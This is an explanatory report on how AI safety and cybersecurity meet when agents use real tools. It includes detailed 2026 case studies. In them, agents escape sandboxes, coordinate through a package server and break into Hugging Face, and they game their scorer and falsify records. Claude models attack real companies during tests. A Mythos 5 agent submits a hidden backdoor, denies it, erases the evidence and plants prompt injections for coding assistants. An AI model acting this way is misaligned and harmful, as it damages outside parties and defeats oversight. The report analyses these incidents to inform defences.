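# AI safety and cybersecurity when AI agents can use real tools

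## What do AI safety and cybersecurity each study, and why does tool access bring them together?

AI safety is the study of whether AI systems do what their makers and users intend, and of how to prevent harm when they do not. Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems and data against people who try to break in, steal, tamper or disrupt. The two fields developed largely separately, but AI agents now bring them together. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal. Agents read email, query databases and run programs, sometimes with their user's own passwords. An agent that goes wrong can therefore do the kind of damage that once required an intruder, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

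### What each field studies

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces AI safety to debates from the mid-2000s about how to keep a future machine of general or superhuman intelligence controllable and beneficial. The field later widened to include accidents in ordinary machine learning, such as unforeseen harmful side effects. The paper defines AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harm to people, environments and institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or working conditions are uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts current research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy and secure systems, and control.

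Misalignment, a central concern of AI safety, means that a model pursues goals, or uses methods, that its user or developer (the company that trains it) did not intend. A common form is reward hacking, in which the model earns a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend, as when a coding model that has to make failing tests pass deletes the tests. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of research on agents, connect the problem with reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model tries things and receives a numerical reward. If the reward only approximates what the designers wanted, training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

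Security has an older and more settled vocabulary than AI safety. Its standard goals are confidentiality (only people with permission can read the data), integrity (nobody without permission can alter the data or the system) and availability (the system works when its rightful users need it). *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), written at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, gives examples for agents. A card number that leaks through an agent's memory is a loss of confidentiality. False information that corrupts the memory damages integrity. An agent stuck in an endless loop can reduce availability by using up computing resources that others need.

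Security analysts also look for an adversary. According to Lin and colleagues, a security problem requires an asset worth having, someone who means to take or damage it, and a weakness that lets them do so. Two common security precautions matter a great deal for agents. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it away from other systems.

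### The agent loop

Every agent has at least two parts: the model, and a harness, the ordinary software that passes the model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, lays out a cycle that applies to almost any agent:

1. The user states a goal. The harness sends it to the model, along with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
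2. The model returns text. This is either an answer for the user or a tool call, a specially structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies its inputs.
3. The harness recognises the tool call and runs the tool.
4. The harness sends the tool's output back to the model as new text.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns an answer without a tool call, and the harness shows this to the user.

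For instance, an agent booking a meeting with Alice and Bob might call one tool to find a free hour and another to create the invitation, then report that the meeting is booked. Longer jobs involve dozens of calls in sequence, and the user may see none of them.

The model only produces text, and the harness acts on that text to use the calendar, so the natural place for a permission check is just before the harness runs the tool. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent and gives it its task and access, sets the rules for that check. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for people who build agents on its model Claude, describes the usual options: approve some tools in advance, block others, or require a person's consent before a call runs. The loop continues after a refusal. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and Claude then typically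 tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Permissions also differ from scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the people in charge have authorised for a task. The harness enforces permissions, but scope may exist only in a written policy or in a manager's head.

Sandboxes have a similar gap. OpenAI ships its coding agent, Codex, with network access off by default, and Codex must ask before editing files outside its working folder. But Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands on the computer. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Even if the sandbox works as intended, an agent could still send email through a connected mail account.

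Tools return their output as text, which creates a different weakness. A web page, a file or a stranger's email joins the same stream of text as the user's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. Rescorla gives the example of a research paper whose opening lines tell any AI reviewer to award ten out of ten. In 2025, a researcher found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 papers on a public preprint site. Harnesses mark where one kind of text ends and another begins, but the marks do not reliably prevent agents from confusing the two, and Rescorla knows of no robust defence.

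With a chatbot, all of this ends in a bad answer on a screen, but an agent can turn the same bad output into a tool call. Rescorla regards the two as essentially one problem, which seems right as a description of the model, but the consequences for other people are very different. A misaligned chatbot could mislead its user, but it could not expose confidential data in a database it had no way to reach. Tool access brings a model's errors and harmful tendencies into the systems that security staff protect, and it gives outsiders who can influence the model a way into those systems.

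### One log line, three causes

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customer email and can query the customer database. The agent attaches the full customer table to an email and sends it to an address outside the company. The harness ran both calls because the agent had permission to read the table and to send email, though nobody had authorised the combination. The log records the time, the email tool, the recipient, the file name and the word "sent". The retailer is the operator, and the customers are affected parties, meaning people harmed by an agent they did not run.

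Perhaps an attacker planted the instruction by sending the customer-service inbox a message with hidden text that told the agent to export the table, and the agent did. Qi and colleagues cite a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The flaw, known as EchoLeak and since patched, allowed a specially crafted email to expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The retailer responds as it would to a break-in. It isolates the message, looks for others like it, and works out what else the agent did after reading it. Clearer instructions to staff would not prevent another such attack, so the retailer also changes the design so that an agent that reads email from outsiders can no longer send customer data outside the company.

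The model may instead have taken a forbidden shortcut. In this case, the agent had to produce a sales summary, but the retailer's reporting tool kept failing, so the model emailed the table to an outside analysis service, although its instructions forbade sending customer data outside the company. Searching the inbox for a malicious email will find nothing. The retailer can block that route, but the model may show the same tendency at any other company that uses it. The developer therefore needs to learn of the incident, check whether training rewarded finishing tasks more than following rules, and test a corrected model in similar situations.

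In the third version, a manager gave a careless order. She typed "send the customer list to the printers", meaning names and postal addresses for a catalogue, and the agent sent everything, including phone numbers and purchase histories. There is no attacker, and arguably no fault in the model. Limiting the agent to the database columns a mailing needs helps, and so does requiring confirmation before any bulk export. Better instructions help too, though Rescorla points out that people struggle to write unambiguous ones even in law and programming, where precision is essential.

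To tell these cases apart, the retailer needs both the log line and the text that the model received before the call, which the harness assembled and can store. That text would include a planted instruction or the manager's order. The shortcut is harder to establish, because part of the evidence is that nobody asked for the action, and the explanation lies in the model's training. Running the task again may not settle it either. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes.

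Some measures make sense whatever the cause. The retailer would cut off the agent's email access that afternoon without waiting for a diagnosis, and least privilege would have reduced the leak in all three versions. Rescorla advises designing the system as though the model were maximally malicious, so that the damage can't exceed what the agent's capabilities allow. But restricting an agent's access also limits the useful work it can do.

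### The dispute over the boundary

Lin and colleagues distinguish the fields by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering harm that an adversary intends. They illustrate why this matters with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. To help Bob detect errors caused by random noise, Alice attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes it from the message *m′* that he receives and checks that CRC(*m′*) = *S*. An adversary, Eve, might change the message exactly as noise would, but she can also attach a new checksum that matches, so Bob's check passes. To detect her changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which nobody can compute without the secret key *k* that she and Bob share.

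This test sorts the remedies for the customer table fairly well. The planted instruction is a security problem, and the careless order is a safety problem. The shortcut also counts as a safety problem, because Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives under safety and describe adversaries as people, such as hackers, criminal groups, states and insiders. But the classification fits the shortcut less well, because a model that meets a refusal and looks for a way around it behaves more like Eve than like noise, and a safeguard built for honest mistakes may not stop it.

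US officials already treat such cases as security problems. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three kinds of security risk that are new with agents. Two are adversarial attacks and deliberate backdoors. The third is a model that nobody has compromised but that games its specifications or pursues misaligned objectives, and so threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. Princeton University researchers, replying to this request, go further and argue that an agent can be a security risk without being misaligned. They count an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts as a security vulnerability, because it enforces the airline's policy inconsistently.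 This stretches the term rather far, because if every unreliable program is a security problem, the label no longer helps anyone decide who should fix it.

Intent is also a less practical test because nobody knows it on the afternoon of the leak, and sometimes it is unclear even when all the facts are known. Rescorla, who also separates safety from security by whether the input is malicious, calls the line "somewhat blurry" and mentions users who ask a chatbot for something its designers meant to prevent, without knowing that there is a limit.

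Ghosh and colleagues start from the harm instead. They treat safety as the property of a whole system that prevents unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security as the part of safety that deals with attackers. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use under AI safety. On this view, all three versions of the leak are one safety failure with the same victims, and the focus is on how the system's parts combine. Access to the database may be reasonable, and so may access to email, but an agent that has both and also reads messages from strangers is a hazard. The retailer could have noticed this beforehand without predicting who might attack.

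The same breadth is less helpful after the leak, because the retailer can't use it to decide whether to hunt for an intruder, call the developer or talk to the manager. Ghosh and colleagues list agent misalignment as both a security risk and a safety risk, then say they will use the two terms interchangeably. Qi and colleagues also want assessment to cover the whole system, including tool calls and other intermediate steps, but they keep more of the distinction by treating safety and robustness separately from privacy and system security.

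That arrangement looks more workable. An operator deciding what access to grant should consider the whole system, because it cannot know in advance what will cause harm. An investigator should ask about intent as soon as the evidence allows, because the repair depends on it. But asking only whether a person meant harm is too narrow. The shortcut case suggests also asking whether the source of the harm will adapt to the next barrier, since a model can do that without any malicious person involved.

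### A precedent in industrial engineering

Engineers of physical systems had reached a similar point a decade earlier. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of accident analysis, to cyberattacks under the name STPA-Sec. It focuses less on the threat that immediately causes a loss and more on the system structure that allowed the vulnerability. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. A controller with wrong information about the machine's state will issue the wrong command, whether a sensor failed or an intruder falsified the reading.

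The analysis works from the top down. Analysts first list unacceptable losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system. Next, they identify commands that would cause harm if given, withheld, mistimed or continued for too long. Finally, they ask how such a command could come about, and at this step STPA-Sec considers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. For the retailer, the harmful command is "send" when the attachment holds customer records and the recipient is outside the company. Analysts derive from this the rule that no such message leaves without approval, and only then consider hackers, shortcuts and careless managers as ways the rule might fail.

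*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* contains the objection that STPA-Sec overlooks problems that are critical for security but not for safety, such as loss of data confidentiality. A leak of the customer table is one such problem, because nothing breaks and nobody is physically hurt, but the wrong people can read the data. An analyst can add disclosure to the list of losses by hand, but a leak is hard to spot in a diagram of who commands what. The proposed adaptation follows the data instead, which for the retailer's agent means tracing a path from the customer table, through the text the model receives, to the email tool.

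## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Like the retailer's agent that emailed a customer table to an outside service, they pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means, but this incident involved about 700 agents and affected another company.

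Several detailed accounts of the break-in exist. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, in late July. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days on OpenAI's premises.

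The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must turn that flaw into a working attack and bring back a "flag", a piece of arbitrary data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

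OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without direct internet access. But they could install software packages from Artifactory, a storage service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch the packages.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble started in training, well before the July test. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it had no way to open. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files, failed, and happened to leave a file of its own there. Four days later, another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note in Artifactory on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes on May 13 and adding their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board.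 The agents didn't have to break in to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write files.

By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. The leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the board or understand its importance.

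On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents kept using their administrator access until the volume of their activity crashed the service late on July 4.

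That outage finally led to a security investigation. On July 5, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the service without the shared login and blocked the route to administrator control. As a side effect, the rebuild wiped the message board. On July 7, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations.

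### The intrusion

Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in Artifactory, and this became the main new board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it.

On July 9, the agents gained a base outside OpenAI by taking over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board, giving the agents a way into Hugging Face.

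The break-in began early on July 11, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose some of their credentials. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on those servers. OpenAI calculates that they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked machines, in under 13 hours. By July 13, they had run code on 41 machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

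OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR counts about 1,200 that used the main board between July 8 and 13, together sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 active on the board as the attack began. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes a later count from Hugging Face's side of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and 13.

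By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, the attack had already weakened considerably. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents had stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, although it suspects that some outside process killed them. The damage might have been worse if they had kept running.

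Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and on July 19 an alert about that activity led the company to start shutting ExploitGym down. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the two companies connected their investigations on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

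### The case as a security failure

Several kinds of boundary failed, most of them more than once, as OpenAI's chronology shows:

| Boundary | When agents crossed it |
|---|---|
| Between agents that should have worked separately | From May 12, and again from July 8 |
| Between the sandbox and the internet | May 26 and July 8 |
| Between ordinary users and administrators of Artifactory | June 26 and July 13 |
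| Between an agent's container and the machine running it | July 9 and July 19 |
| Between OpenAI and other organisations' systems | A Modal customer's application on July 9, Hugging Face from July 11 |

The most ordinary of the causes was the shared login. Many research workloads used the same one, and it let agents write as well as read. Under least privilege, each agent would have had its own login that could only read the packages its task required. When agents found a flaw that turned the shared login into administrator access, every workload that held it had a possible way to gain that access. Removing the login in July was sensible but didn't end the messages, because the minimal access needed to install packages still let agents leave text where others could find it.

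The agents also used Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections from the sandbox, but the agents could send requests to Artifactory, which did have a connection, and they found ways to make it forward them. On July 9, an agent broke out of its container and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but they didn't cover the route through Artifactory, which the agent then used successfully.

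Several of the flaws were unknown even to JFrog, so OpenAI could not have patched them in advance. Fixing them one at a time did not work either, because after OpenAI closed the June route to administrator control, the agents found another on July 13. In a July 28 blog post about Hugging Face's technical timeline, Willison points to Artifactory release notes that list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Anyone running such agents should probably assume that the software the agents can reach has undiscovered flaws, and plan for what happens when the agents exploit one.

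People also had several chances to intervene. The first came in late May, when a team saw the messages. Responders had a better chance on June 27, because they knew about the board and knew that agents were using Artifactory to reach other machines. Their decision to let the run continue looks bad in hindsight, but it is easier to understand given that this was a hacking test, in which scanning a network could pass for part of the exercise. On July 5, responders treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server, which left the agents' tendency to coordinate and look for exits unchanged. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

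Hugging Face had security weaknesses of its own. Its systems would run code hidden in an uploaded dataset, and one compromised worker process gave access to credentials for many other systems. After the attack, which spread over a weekend, Hugging Face closed those paths and set up alerts that page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### The case as an alignment failure

Better security would have contained the agents, but weak security doesn't explain why they attacked a company when their task involved a single piece of software. They were told to use only the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. Part of the explanation is that agents could not complete some tasks that way.

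In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. That is 22% of the test, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' board came from this group. To see how lopsided this is, suppose that the board discussed 100 different tasks. Then 93 of them were among the 198 unsolved tasks, and 7 were among the other 700:

- unsolved tasks: 93 ÷ 198 = 47% discussed
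- other tasks: 7 ÷ 700 = 1% discussed

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board. The true number of discussed tasks cancels out of this ratio. Because 93% is rounded, the ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

This is strong evidence that the trouble was concentrated in tasks without a known solution, but it doesn't show exactly why. An agent stops once it solves its task and submits the answer, so one that can't solve its task may run for days and has far more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the board. Failure and long running time went together, so the calculation can't separate their effects.

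The 198 tasks that no model had solved are also not necessarily impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, which is more than the number left unsolved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some impossible tasks by cheating. Cheating could have worked because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was right.

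OpenAI had trained the internal model to persist and to work with other agents, which are useful traits in a model meant for long projects. On ExploitGym, the agents rarely gave up, so a bad task led to a long search. As they ran out of legitimate options, they turned to options outside their scope. This behavior had become more common during the model's training.

Many agents recognised what they were doing. METR read their chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes as it reasons, and found agents stating that their task did not authorise attacks on Hugging Face. One continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others took part but set some limits. For example, agents using stolen credentials vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because they considered it social engineering, which means manipulating a person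 to gain access. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

The board made it harder for agents to stay restrained. OpenAI describes an agent that had paused after deciding not to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. This resembles prompt injection, since the agent obeyed text from a source with no authority over it, but the text came from another agent rather than an outside attacker. Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own task because the results might help the others, occasionally after another agent had pressed them to.

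### What the agents were looking for

The accounts agree that this was reward hacking, but they differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Its August technical report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer, the program that would determine whether they had passed, worked.

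According to METR, the agents broke into Hugging Face because of a mistake. Soon after the board appeared, they worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and wrongly concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and would fail an agent that had the right flag but no legitimate attack. They tried to fool this check by tampering with the scoring, changing the target software or faking the evidence. Some agents falsified parts of their own records. The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping that earlier ExploitGym runs stored there would reveal how the scorer worked.

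OpenAI had never turned the check on. Many agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had, and OpenAI acknowledges that the effort did not raise their scores.

METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on July 11, based on their reasoning. The model could assign several motives to each agent. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

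These percentages are uncertain. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and it warns that the two motives are hard to tell apart because an agent might want a record of another agent's attempt for either purpose. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its analysis. About 5% of the attackers were instances of that same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

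Even so, METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. Agents that already had the flags had little reason to steal them, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's August summary partly supports this view, because it calls the search for solutions a primary driver but adds that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents going. If agents were only after answers, a developer could respond by keeping the answers out of reach, but that would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were trying to make their use of them look legitimate.

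### Which single change could have stopped it?

The most promising security change would have been to remove Artifactory from the evaluation, or to replace it with a fixed, read-only store of packages that had no internet connection. Agents would then have lost both their message board and their main way out. The refused connection of July 9 suggests that the remaining network controls might then have held. OpenAI made roughly this change on July 20, when it cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory entirely. Making it earlier would not have guaranteed containment, because some workloads could also browse through a separate web cache, which agents had used to reach Hugging Face in May.

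Stopping the run on June 27 would have worked only if OpenAI had kept it stopped. OpenAI did pause its evaluations in early July, but its diagnosis was too narrow, and the agents got out again soon after the restart. The same problem affects a proposal that draws on both AI safety and cybersecurity, to have another model read the agents' reasoning and raise an alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. However, that estimate comes from monitors that OpenAI improved with hindsight, and a page only helps if the person who receives it halts the run, which the person on call in June did not do.

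On the alignment side, OpenAI could have left out the 198 unsolved tasks. Judging by the board's traffic, this would have removed most of the pressure. But if the creators' estimate is right, at least 70 impossible tasks would have remained, and only one agent needs to find a way out and tell the others. Leaving out the unsolved tasks would also have made the test worse at measuring maximum ability, because those are the tasks where progress would show. Giving agents an accepted way to report broken tasks, and rewarding them for using it, would keep the hard tasks while still letting agents stop. OpenAI now trains for this, but nobody knows how many of the 700 agents would have done it.

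Correcting the agents' mistake about the scorer might have taken less effort than any of these. If the instructions had said that only the flag counted, many agents would probably have submitted their flags on July 9 or 10 and finished before the attack began. Hugging Face would have avoided the attack, but OpenAI would have recorded many passes that its models had not earned.

OpenAI could have removed a service that its staff had already seen agents misuse, and of the changes considered here, this was the most likely to have prevented the intrusion. A model that reliably stayed within its scope would have protected Hugging Face whatever route was open, which no security measure can do, but OpenAI did not have such a model in July.

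## How do other agent incidents differ in cause?

OpenAI's agents had to escape their sandbox before they could attack Hugging Face. In the other incidents that came to light in 2026, agents mostly had internet access from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together cases with different failures. Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so on purpose. In Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website during ordinary research, not a hacking test.

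### Anthropic's agents and the "simulated" internet

After OpenAI's announcement on July 21, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. It described three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found a fourth in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises made by Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. The agent had to retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym, but from a fictional company's machine. The prompts incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems were in scope.

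In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In four separate runs it got stuck, searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised the website as real and attacked it anyway. Across the four runs, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account. Anthropic later replayed parts of one run and interrupted the model with questions. When asked, the model said the company was real 89% of the time. It said it had permission to access the system 75% of the time, reasoning that a site with the right name that was reachable from the exercise must be part of it. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

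Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic supplies only to selected organisations, found a document inside its exercise that told employees to install a certain Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. Early on, it noticed that PyPI's bot defences seemed "like the REAL internet" and reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be unacceptable. One step later, it concluded that the internet was simulated. It spent most of the run trying to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

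The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

The third model, an unreleased Anthropic research model, lost its target when the exercise automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It then scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into another company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

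The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model made its own target unreachable by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed, and it tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Between these attempts, it broke into an unrelated party's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

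### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged its first three cases to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It had given the models false information about their environment and then told them to attack targets. Test builders often add realistic details, so a realistic target didn't prove that the models had left the exercise. Anthropic also thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

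Mistaking the internet for a simulation never explained Opus 4.7's actions well, because the model had identified the company as real. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July view. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based mainly on what Claude had written.

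Much of the new evidence comes from resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in the recorded run, often after editing what it has just read. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic then added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before.

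This suggests that the model's stated belief had little effect on its behaviour, but a further test showed that it had some. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. The model gave up its belief only when the evidence was unambiguous.

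Opus 4.7 responded to different information. Evidence that the target was an established business made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the site in about two-thirds of replays. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in those replays the model mostly read the site without changing anything. A firm note from the operator cut engagement to zero. For this model, the most important operational mistake seems to have been failing to state the scope.

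In July, Anthropic saw some reason for optimism because the research model, the newest of the three, was the one that stopped by itself. This now looks more like luck, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. However, when Anthropic offered it an accepted way to end a broken task without penalty, it took the offer every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Together with the Opus 4.6 case, this is fairly good evidence for giving agents a way to do this, which OpenAI's agents also lacked on ExploitGym.

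Anthropic used AI models to grade most of these replays and trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages. Even so, the July explanation is incomplete, because the open connection explains how the agents could reach real companies but not why a model would delete a user's account at a company it had recognised as real. Isolating the exercises would have prevented all four incidents.

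### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Like OpenAI, it tested the models with their filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two versions of a simulated corporate network. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet services during that run and used them to put attack tools online.

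AISI's agents caused trouble because their permission to use the internet was broader than the use AISI intended, which was downloads. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell them to leave strangers alone. No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to.

Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's attempt at a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the real target is expected to install. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reconstructs how the agent chose its victim. The agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a code repository whose name matched one of the exercise's keywords. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the agent's record of recent network lookups. The agent concluded from these coincidences that a machine in the exercise would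 automatically install that developer's software.

The agent proposed a change to that software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The change fixed a real bug but also contained a hidden program for installing malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the hidden program and publicly warned the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The agent denied the accusation, rewrote its code to remove the evidence, and used a second fake account to vouch for the first. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir began to doubt his judgement, but he ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

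The same agent also hid instructions on GitHub for AI coding assistants to find and obey. This made an agent the attacker in a prompt injection, which security staff usually think of as something an outsider does to an agent. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. Its own systems detected the activity only on July 28, when a general security monitor flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

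As with the unsolved tasks in OpenAI's test, a bad task contributed to the behaviour. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within scope. But AISI also saw this behaviour when the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole cause.

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour in October. In the AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent just before it submitted the malicious code and simulated every tool response. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay they observed, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that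 the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

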